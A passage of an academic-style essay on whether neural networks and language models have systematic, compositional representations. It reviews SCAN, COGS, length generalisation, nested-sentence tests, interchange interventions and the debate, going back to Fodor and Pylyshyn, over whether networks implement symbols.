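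This worked well with an ordinary transformer, which had an error rate below 1% on the word-level tests from SCAN and COGS. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* adds that networks trained in this way match people's answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people also take shortcuts and make characteristic mistakes. But Lake and Baroni's network failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and on the new sentence structures in COGS.

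This result is the clearest evidence that recombining words and extending structures are different abilities. A network can use a new verb in every familiar construction, which is most of what people mean by systematicity, and still fail on longer constructions. The result also partly supplies the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, since training that rewards only systematicity made this network systematic with words. They could reply that children don't receive such a curriculum, though ordinary conversation also constantly uses familiar words in new ways.

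Writing out intermediate steps helps too. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), small transformers learned to apply five functions in a row, with five options at each step, giving 3,125 possible sequences. They trained on a very small share of these sequences and generalised to the rest when they wrote out the result of each step. Each step then applied a familiar function to a new input. The transformers handled many new combinations, but every sequence had five steps.

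### Which tasks can a transformer extend to any length?

*Length generalisation* is the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) summarises experiments with transformers trained from scratch, which manage it on some tasks but apparently not on most. Small changes can matter a great deal. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which networks with 50 million to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. After training on 30-digit numbers, however, length generalisation appeared in tests with 60-digit numbers.

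Theorists have tried to explain such differences. In 2025 Huang and colleagues proved that, given an idealised learning procedure, transformers extend to any length exactly those tasks that one can program in a small language known as C-RASP. Its programs count the symbols so far and compare the counts. Yang and colleagues give the example of checking whether brackets match when they are nested at most four deep:

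1. At every point in the string, subtract the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The result must lie between 0 and 4.
2. At the end of the string, the two numbers must be equal.

Without the upper limit of 4, the same program works for any depth. A network that had learned it exactly would be productive in its behaviour, since it could classify strings of any length and depth. But it would not need constituents, because the program never represents which bracket closes which, or that one pair lies inside another. So even unlimited success on this task would not show whether the network builds structures out of parts.

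Using two kinds of bracket makes the task harder. In "( [ ) ]" each kind is balanced on its own, but the pairs cross instead of nesting. A system that only counted each kind separately would wrongly accept the string. A useful test of productivity therefore needs items that a network has to match with one another.

The theory also limits what a finite test can guarantee. Suppose we know that a network follows some C-RASP program of at most a certain size, and we want to check that it is the right one. There are only finitely many such programs, so testing all inputs up to some length would be enough to rule out every wrong one. Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size limit, even for programs with only two levels of counting. A network could therefore pass every test up to the length we chose and still fail on longer inputs.

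Real computers store numbers with fixed precision. For transformers with that restriction, Yang and colleagues do find a limit on how long the example strings need to be, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. If the length doubled with every added symbol, a program of 100 symbols could require strings of about 10³⁰ symbols. This is the worst case, and simple tasks need far shorter strings. Deciding whether a string has more a's than b's requires only fairly short examples.

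In practice, the choice of training data makes a large difference. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) derives a trade-off between the length and the amount of training data, and according to its subtitle, a few long strings can beat many short ones. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and Schwarzschild (2025) found that a network trained on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one can handle longer examples of both. This coincided with the two tasks using the same attention heads. A shared operation that works on different contents is roughly what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, though the network still needed long examples of the related task.

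### Nested sentences in people and models

English has a version of the bracket problem. In "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", the first noun goes with the last verb, the second with the second-last, and so on. Counting the nouns and verbs is not enough to tell who chased whom.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, asked language models 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nested clauses. Half the sentences were plausible. The others had the same structure but described unlikely events, such as bicycles taxiing or mailmen seating waiters, so that a model could not guess the answer from what usually happens. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of the questions correctly at the first level and between 24% and 52% at the sixth. From the third level on, they did better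 on the plausible sentences, and the gap grew with depth.

These models are old now, and the figures don't show what current ones can do. The comparison between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode is still informative. In that mode the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are its scores on the easiest questions, such as who did what:

| Levels of nesting | Plausible, without reasoning | Implausible, without reasoning | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
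|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 87.0% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, the model evidently relied on plausibility once the nesting became deep. With reasoning, depth hardly mattered between the second and sixth levels, even for absurd sentences. Results on other questions were more mixed. With reasoning, the model scored only about 60% at the sixth level on questions about chains of causes and consequences. When it had to count the people or things in a sentence, reasoning sometimes led it away from the right answer.

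Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people on sentences with up to four levels. Accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% at one level to 67% at two and 39% at three, then unexpectedly rose to 72% at four. The test used one sentence per level and three people per sentence, so it shows little about people in general except that they also find such sentences hard.

### Can a network blame its memory?

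Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's trouble with nested sentences to limited memory. They distinguished *competence*, the rules a person knows, from *performance*, what the person can do with limited memory and attention. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* suggests that the same distinction may excuse some failures of neural networks. That seems fair in principle, but without a requirement for evidence, the distinction could excuse any failure.

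There is some evidence that people know grammar they can't always apply. Madhusudan and colleagues remark that any linguistics undergraduate can diagram a sentence that is nearly impossible to follow by ear. The student doesn't learn new grammar from having paper and time, so they must have known it already. The equivalent test for a network is to give it more room to work, without changing its weights, and see whether it succeeds where it had failed.

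Claude's results come close to this. A model that writes out its reasoning can store intermediate results in the text and read them again later with the same weights, much as a Turing machine uses extra tape. A defender of Fodor could point out that this text consists of discrete symbols with constituents, so the system that succeeds is partly a Classical one, but the same is true of a student who works through a problem on paper.

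The model may have lacked processing steps rather than memory. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes language models as having practically perfect access to large amounts of information. But they have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps they can use to match nouns with verbs before they must answer, and writing gives them more steps as well as more storage.

A failure can also come from a misunderstood task. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues tested whether transformers choose the right form of a verb in nested sentences. The transformers were almost perfect on short ones but fell below chance on long ones, where people generally did better. A network that had lost track of the noun would be right half the time, so something, perhaps another noun in the sentence, must have biased these networks towards the wrong answer. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that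 the people had received instructions and the networks had not. When he put two example sentences before each test sentence, a large model beat the human scores on almost all the nested structures, and eight examples improved the results further. Eight sentences are far too few to teach a model English grammar, so they probably showed it which of its abilities to use.

*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) recommends a more controlled version of this test. The experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to "was" and "were" after "The report that the senators that the journalist interviewed criticised", making each noun singular or plural in turn and varying how deeply the clauses are nested. Letting the model finish the sentence freely would be a poor test because many different verbs would be acceptable.

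Limited memory does not explain other failures. "Jump twice" is two words long, and the networks that failed on it handled much longer commands with familiar verbs. "The baby liked the hedgehog" is no harder to remember than "The baby liked the cake". The networks that failed to add 20-digit numbers probably had enough capacity, since similar networks could add 60-digit numbers after training on 30-digit ones. In each case the difficulty depended on what was in the training data, whereas difficulty caused by limited memory should depend on how much the network has to remember.

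If a network fails because of limited resources, training it on longer examples should not move the point of failure much, but giving it extra working steps should. If it has only learned patterns that fit its training data, the point of failure should move with that data. Lake and Baroni's networks seem to have failed for the second reason, since they got hardly any sequences right except the shortest in the test. A network can also fail for both reasons, in which case either remedy will help a little.

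### Compositional vectors, uncompositional behaviour

These failures are puzzling given the results with DISCOVER. A network with general codes for "hedgehog" and for "object" should be able to combine them, but Kim and Linzen's networks often couldn't.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may have compositional representations only for combinations that appeared in its training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word. In a famous example, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" comes out close to the vector for "queen". The vectors seem to have parts for royalty and gender. But word2vec is only a lookup table, and nothing in its design ties one entry to another. Training on text produced the pattern among these four words. If "queen" had been missing from the text, its entry would have remained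 arbitrary, and the sum would not have come out close to it.

The example shows that vectors can follow a regular pattern even when the mechanism that produced them couldn't extend it to new sentences. Whether this happens in larger networks is an open question, as McCoy and colleagues say. A transformer calculates each sentence's vector from its words instead of looking it up in a table, and this calculation might work for new sentences, which a table can't handle.

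A network may also represent a new combination correctly but fail to use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to predict numbers in problems that recombined a set of hidden, or *latent*, variables. The transformer did well on new problems of the familiar kind, and the researchers could decode the latent variables from its activity. It failed on unfamiliar combinations because it did not use the variables it had represented. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as its input.

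*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) reports a similar result. Its transformers had a bottleneck, with one part summarising the examples and another making predictions from the summary. On many tasks the summaries contained the correct latent variables, but the predictions were no better than those of ordinary transformers on either familiar or unfamiliar problems. The part that made the predictions had not learned to use the variables.

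DISCOVER could help distinguish these explanations if researchers withheld combinations from the network as well as from the analysis. They could train an encoder and a decoder on sentences in which "hedgehog" appears only as the subject, then use DISCOVER to predict the vector for a sentence in which it is the object. If the decoder decoded the predicted vector correctly but not the encoder's actual vector, the encoder would have failed to build the new combination, as in the word2vec example. If the two vectors matched and the decoder decoded both incorrectly, the encoder would have built the combination and the decoder would be at fault, as in Kobayashi and colleagues' transformer.

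## What does passing or failing the tests show?

In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn used what people can think to argue for how their thoughts must be built. Many studies that claim to answer them measure only what networks do. Vegner and colleagues therefore distinguish systematic behaviour, which means handling familiar parts correctly in new arrangements, from systematic representations, which means internal states that reuse the same parts in each arrangement. The 1988 argument is about representations, so a good score on a behavioural test is at most evidence that a network's representations are systematic. How strong that evidence is depends on the test, and Vegner and colleagues work through three cases.

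### What behaviour can show

Passing a test shows very little if a network can do so without the ability that the test is meant to measure, as networks did by using shortcuts in SCAN. Vegner and colleagues describe another example, in which researchers trained a transformer on taxi journeys through Manhattan. It predicted the next turn very well without having learned an accurate street map. The map implied by its routes contained roads that do not exist, and far fewer of its routes were valid when the researchers forced it to take detours. Failing a test also shows very little if the difficulty lies in something irrelevant to that ability, such as the way COGS numbers its variables.

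Fodor and Pylyshyn care most about success on a good test, which they hold a network could achieve only if it had systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues would still want to look inside the network before accepting this. If a network passed without such representations, the 1988 argument would fail, and they say this would be a major theoretical breakthrough.

If a good test is one that only a system with systematic representations can pass, there can never be a counterexample, because any network that passed without them would just show that the test was bad. To keep the question open, researchers have to define the test by what is new in it, such as a word in a position where it never occurred in training. This requires control over the training data, so Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train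 themselves.

A network that fails a good test may lack systematic representations, or it may have them but be unable to use them. Psychologists face the same problem with infants, and have argued for decades about when children understand that hidden objects continue to exist. A baby who does not look for a toy under a cloth may not know that the toy still exists, or may just have lost interest. With a network, researchers can at least inspect the representations directly.

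### When an internal test fails

Internal tests are similarly ambiguous. The five image networks failed `is_causal` either because they had no constituents that affected their answers or because the ablation missed them.

How much a failure shows depends on how often the test detects constituents in networks that have them. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a network has constituents, and her test finds them in 90% of the networks that have them and wrongly reports them in 10% of those that don't. If the network fails, the chance that it has constituents drops to 10%. If the test instead found constituents in only 30% of the networks that have them, a failure would lower the chance only to 44%.

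Researchers can estimate these rates by running a test on networks whose structure they already know. McCoy and colleagues did this on a small scale when they tried DISCOVER on two encoders they had built by hand. If a test has never found constituents in a network known to have them, a negative result from it deserves little weight.

The same rates determine how strongly a pass supports the claim that a network has constituents. If a test finds constituents in every network, including those that have none, the chance that a network has them stays at 50% after a pass.

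### When any mapping will do

To claim that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables. *Distributed alignment search*, a common method, learns this mapping by optimisation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, takes the part of the second run's vector that is supposed to hold a variable, and substitutes it for the same part in the first run. The network should then give the answer that the algorithm would give if that variable had its value from the second input. The share of cases in which it does so is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

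Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the mapping can be any reversible function, this standard can't distinguish between algorithms for the same task. Under a few assumptions, every algorithm for a task then matches every network that performs it. The main assumptions are that each layer keeps different inputs distinct and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some vector that would produce it.

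A network can pass an intervention test for constituents even if its representations have none. In an extreme case, a network could have a separate node for each of the 100 sentences of the form "cats chase dogs" that can be made from ten nouns. Node 37 stands for "cats chase dogs" and node 62 for "dogs chase dogs". A researcher writes a table that pairs each node with a subject and an object. To change the subject from cats to dogs, she looks up node 37, finds (cats, dogs), changes the first entry to dogs, looks up (dogs, dogs) and switches on node 62. The network now behaves as if dogs were doing the chasing, so it passes the test. But all the structure is in the researcher's table, and the network itself consists of the atomic nodes that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised.

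Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can learn such mappings in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. In one experiment, Pythia language models read sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and had to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded which name was repeated. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, the interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% for untrained models with random weights. The mappings also worked, though less well, on two small models that had completed their training without learning the task.

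In another experiment, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear mappings found the two comparisons fairly well in the early layers but much less well in the third, while flexible mappings found them almost perfectly in every layer. Where the network appears to make its comparisons therefore depends on which kind of mapping a researcher uses.

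The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model tested, these did badly at first and improved as the model did, which is how a useful test should behave. But linear mappings are the right choice only if networks store their variables linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a strict limit on the mappings may miss real variables and a loose one may find variables that are not there. They know of no principled way to choose between the two.

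For Fodor, a constituent has to be available to later processes, so one could limit the mapping used to read it from a vector to what the rest of the network can compute. If reading HORIZONTAL takes an eight-layer mapping and the network has only two layers left, the network is probably not using HORIZONTAL in that form.

Another remedy is to test the mapping on cases that were not used to learn it. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited set of examples. The researcher's table would fail such a test because it has no entry for a sentence that she left out. When Sutter and colleagues learned a mapping with one set of names and tested it with different names, its accuracy was low, though similar mappings had worked on new sentences about familiar names. The choice of unseen cases therefore matters as much here as in tests of behaviour.

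DISCOVER combines both remedies, a restrictive formula and a test on withheld pairs. A researcher with a table of 100 arbitrary nodes could not pass that test.

### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Linear mappings can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an intervention can change a network's answer through a pathway the network does not normally use.

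Suppose that one part of a network holds two numbers. The first is 1 if cats are the subject and −1 if dogs are, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second number, and a positive value would push the answer towards "cats", but in practice it is always 0. The network gets its information about the subject by some other route. A researcher now takes the state (1, 0) from a sentence about cats and copies all or part of it into a sentence about dogs, where the state is (−1, 0):

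| What the researcher copies | New state | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | (1, 0) | none |
| only the part along the direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | towards "cats" |
| only the part along the direction (1, −1) | (0, −1) | away from "cats" |

Copying along (1, 1) works because this direction mixes the two numbers, so a difference in the unused number changes the one that later layers read. The network then answers as though cats were the subject. The researcher might conclude that this part of the network represents the subject, although it normally doesn't affect the answer.

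Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in a language model doing the task with two names, in a layer that earlier research had found contributed almost nothing to the task. Copying along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, whereas copying the layer's entire activity increased it by 8%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) describe this comparison as a warning sign in *Whose Effect Is It?*.

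They also explain when it will occur. If a state is divided into parts at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect, as in the table, where the two directions have opposite effects and the whole has none. Distributed alignment search is normally trained to find a direction that makes the desired answer as likely as possible, which favours such parts.

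The excess can be large. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction in the last state before the output of a small language model that was completing film reviews. Copying along this direction moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the whole review with a different one. In another sentence, copying along a trained direction at the word "very" moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole input, although copying everything at that word had almost no effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training goal, aiming for the effect the network itself produces.

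They recommend that researchers always measure the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. If that has no effect, success with a part of the state is not evidence that the network uses that place. But passing this check is not enough. In a toy network that Makelov and colleagues constructed, copying along the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, so the size of the effect would not show that the direction is misleading.

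In a reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and others disputed that such effects are illusions and suggested that well-supported cases might be evidence of "latent causal structure". They may be right, but a pathway that operates only with outside interference does not meet Fodor's first condition for concepts, which requires them to cause the mental events that actually occur.

This problem is less likely to affect the main interventions on language models in the previous sections. McCoy and colleagues fitted DISCOVER to a model's vectors rather than its answers, and Feng and Steinhardt averaged differences between vectors. Their edits could still have activated an unused pathway, but neither method involved training that would have selected one.

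### Signs of a language of thought, or the thing itself?

Whether passing a well-designed test shows that a network has a language of thought depends on how the tested property relates to one. In a 2023 article, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum list six properties of a language of thought: discrete constituents, logical operators, independence of fillers from roles, predicate-argument structure (as when BROWN applies to a cow), availability to many kinds of inference regardless of what the thought is about, and abstract content, which lets one symbol cover things that look nothing alike.

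McGrath and colleagues responded by asking whether such properties constitute a language of thought or are only signs of one. For example, a temperature of 39 °C constitutes a fever but is only a sign of flu, which is one of several possible explanations for it.

If the six properties constitute a language of thought, a network that has them has one, however it works internally. If they are only signs of one, a network could have them for some other reason. That would also weaken the case for a language of thought in people, since psychologists infer it from the same signs.

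Passing or failing may show different things for different properties. For Fodor, having constituents that combine and act as causes is a large part of having symbols, and those constituents explain systematic behaviour. On his view, the edits to GPT-OSS test directly for such constituents, provided that recoverable ones count, while a score on COGS measures behaviour that is evidence of them. Tests for logical operators can be of either kind. Correct answers to problems that contain "not" are evidence of an operator, but finding one internal process that negates any thought it is applied to would amount to finding the operator.

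### Do networks implement symbols?

Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that recent results support them. Transformers have no built-in symbols for subjects or objects, but the edits to GPT-OSS suggest that training produced something like them. If the best way to predict how a model's answer will change is by which word fills which role, then the symbolic theory explains the model's thinking, and the vectors are just how the model stores its symbols.

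This reading can also explain many failures, since a computer with faulty memory still runs a program, but it should not be used to excuse every failure. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* notes that the groups of components researchers find in language models often stop working after small changes to the input. For example, the group that finds the right name after "Kristi gave it to" fails when the syntax varies slightly, even though its individual components are often quite modular. A general rule for finding the recipient would be less fragile.

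A network trained on controlled data could provide strong evidence against this reading. It would have to use words correctly in positions where they had not appeared during training, while an internal test known to be good at detecting constituents found only separate codes for whole combinations. GPT-OSS's arithmetic is the closest result so far. The model solved nearly all the problems, but DISCOVER could not predict the pairs withheld from it. The result is far from decisive, because this failure may reflect a limitation of DISCOVER.

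### Can we do without symbols?

In 1986 Rumelhart and McClelland presented a network that learned to form the past tense of English verbs. It used the same set of connections to produce regular forms such as "walked" and irregular ones such as "went", and it contained no rule for adding "-ed". McClelland and others have since argued that rules and symbols summarise what a mind does but do not cause it.

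Networks now perform better than they did in 1986, which makes this view more attractive. One of the most relevant experiments is in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), which used a task that Piantadosi and colleagues gave to people in 2016. Participants saw sets of one to five objects that differed in size, colour and shape, and had to work out what an invented word such as "wudsy" meant. After each set they learned which objects were wudsy. The rule might be "blue", "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set".

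The best existing models of how people learn these rules are explicitly symbolic. They start with a library of logical operators, combine them into candidate rules, and calculate how probable each rule is given the examples. Loo and colleagues gave language models the same task in words, with objects such as "medium blue rectangle". In four experiments, they found that language models fit human behaviour "at least as" well as the symbolic models. This is a weaker claim than that language models fit better, although it is sometimes reported as a victory for them.

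Loo and colleagues set two conditions for taking language models seriously as a rival theory. The models must fit human data at least as well as symbolic models do, and they must not simply implement the symbolic theory in a different medium. The researchers argue that the second condition also holds, because the language models made qualitatively different predictions about which rules people infer.

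This is good evidence that these language models don't implement that particular symbolic theory, but much weaker evidence that they use no symbols. A language model might combine logical operators that differ from the standard ones, or that work on a narrower range of subjects, and Loo and colleagues discuss both possibilities. They conclude that language models may embody a new theory of what the basic elements of logical thought are, not that such elements don't exist. The models' agreement with human learners may also come partly from training on a vast amount of text by people who use words like "or" and "only".

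Researchers would have strong evidence against explanations that do without symbols if they found a single process for OR inside such a model that combined any two properties in the same way, and if disabling it removed every rule that uses OR but left the other rules intact. The edits to GPT-OSS already create some difficulty for these explanations, because anyone who rejects symbols has to explain why moving "polite" from one role to another has such a predictable effect on the rest of the sentence.

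### Do networks approximate symbols?

Smolensky's view lies between the two: symbolic descriptions capture something real about a network, but only approximately, and an exact account would have to refer to the units. This view fits the mixed results well, such as GPT-OSS's partial mixing of grammatical roles with word order. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead language models to respond unsafely to dangerous requests. That is hard to explain if the models respond only to the meaning and structure of a sentence.

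McCoy and colleagues base part of their case on the vectors at GPT-OSS's full stops. A separate network reconstructed sentences less accurately from these vectors (0.71) than from DISCOVER's idealised versions of them (0.96). But DISCOVER started from the correct sentence, so a fairer comparison would start from the real vector alone. One could search for the sentence whose DISCOVER vector is closest to the real one, then pass that DISCOVER vector to the separate network. If accuracy rose to about 0.96, the real vector must have contained a complete but noisy structure. If it stayed near 0.71, the missing details were probably not in the real vector.

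The approximation view also needs a prediction that could turn out false, since any result between perfect structure and none might seem to fit it. McCoy and colleagues' version predicts that the departures from the ideal structure are mostly noise. That would be wrong if replacing real vectors with idealised ones made a model worse at a wide range of ordinary tasks, because the departures must then have been useful. Smolensky could accept that result, because he expects an exact account to go beyond symbols. His version would be hard to defend if the departures steadily disappeared as networks improved, because the symbolic description would then be as exact as it is for a computer.

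### Do symbols describe the problem and networks the mechanism?

Griffiths, Lake and others argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the two sides have been answering different questions. The paper uses Marr's example of a bird. Aerodynamics explains why wings of a certain shape produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how the bird produces it. If logic is like aerodynamics and a neural network is like the feathers and muscles, then behaviour that agrees with logic doesn't prove that the mind contains logical rules.

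This reading explains why networks and people make similar mistakes. For example, both are less accurate at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with common knowledge. A mechanism that only approximates logic could easily behave like this, whereas a symbolic theory has to add another process that interferes with the logic.

The essay also suggests that networks get their symbol-like abilities from their training data. Language, computer code and mathematics are symbolic systems, and a network trained to reproduce them has to approximate them. The essay notes that modern networks show these abilities only after training on such data. Networks trained on video from head-mounted cameras, or on only as many words of text as a child hears, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

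The essay, by McCoy, Pavlick and others, leaves open how much symbolic structure the mechanism itself contains. It says the truth probably lies between networks that implement traditional symbol systems and networks so different that theories should drop symbols. The reading is therefore compatible with considerable symbolic structure in GPT-OSS's vectors. But the more accurately a symbolic description predicts the effects of editing those vectors, the less reason there is to think symbols describe only the problem and not the mechanism.

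A network trained only on raw video could test the essay's claim that networks need data from symbolic systems to develop symbols. If it developed reusable codes for objects and for roles such as "chaser" and "chased", and these worked for pairs it had never seen together, its symbols could not have come from symbolic training data. One could reply that chasing itself has a structure that any good account of the problem would include. But the essay's claim would still be wrong, and Fodor's view that thought has its structure before any language would look considerably stronger.
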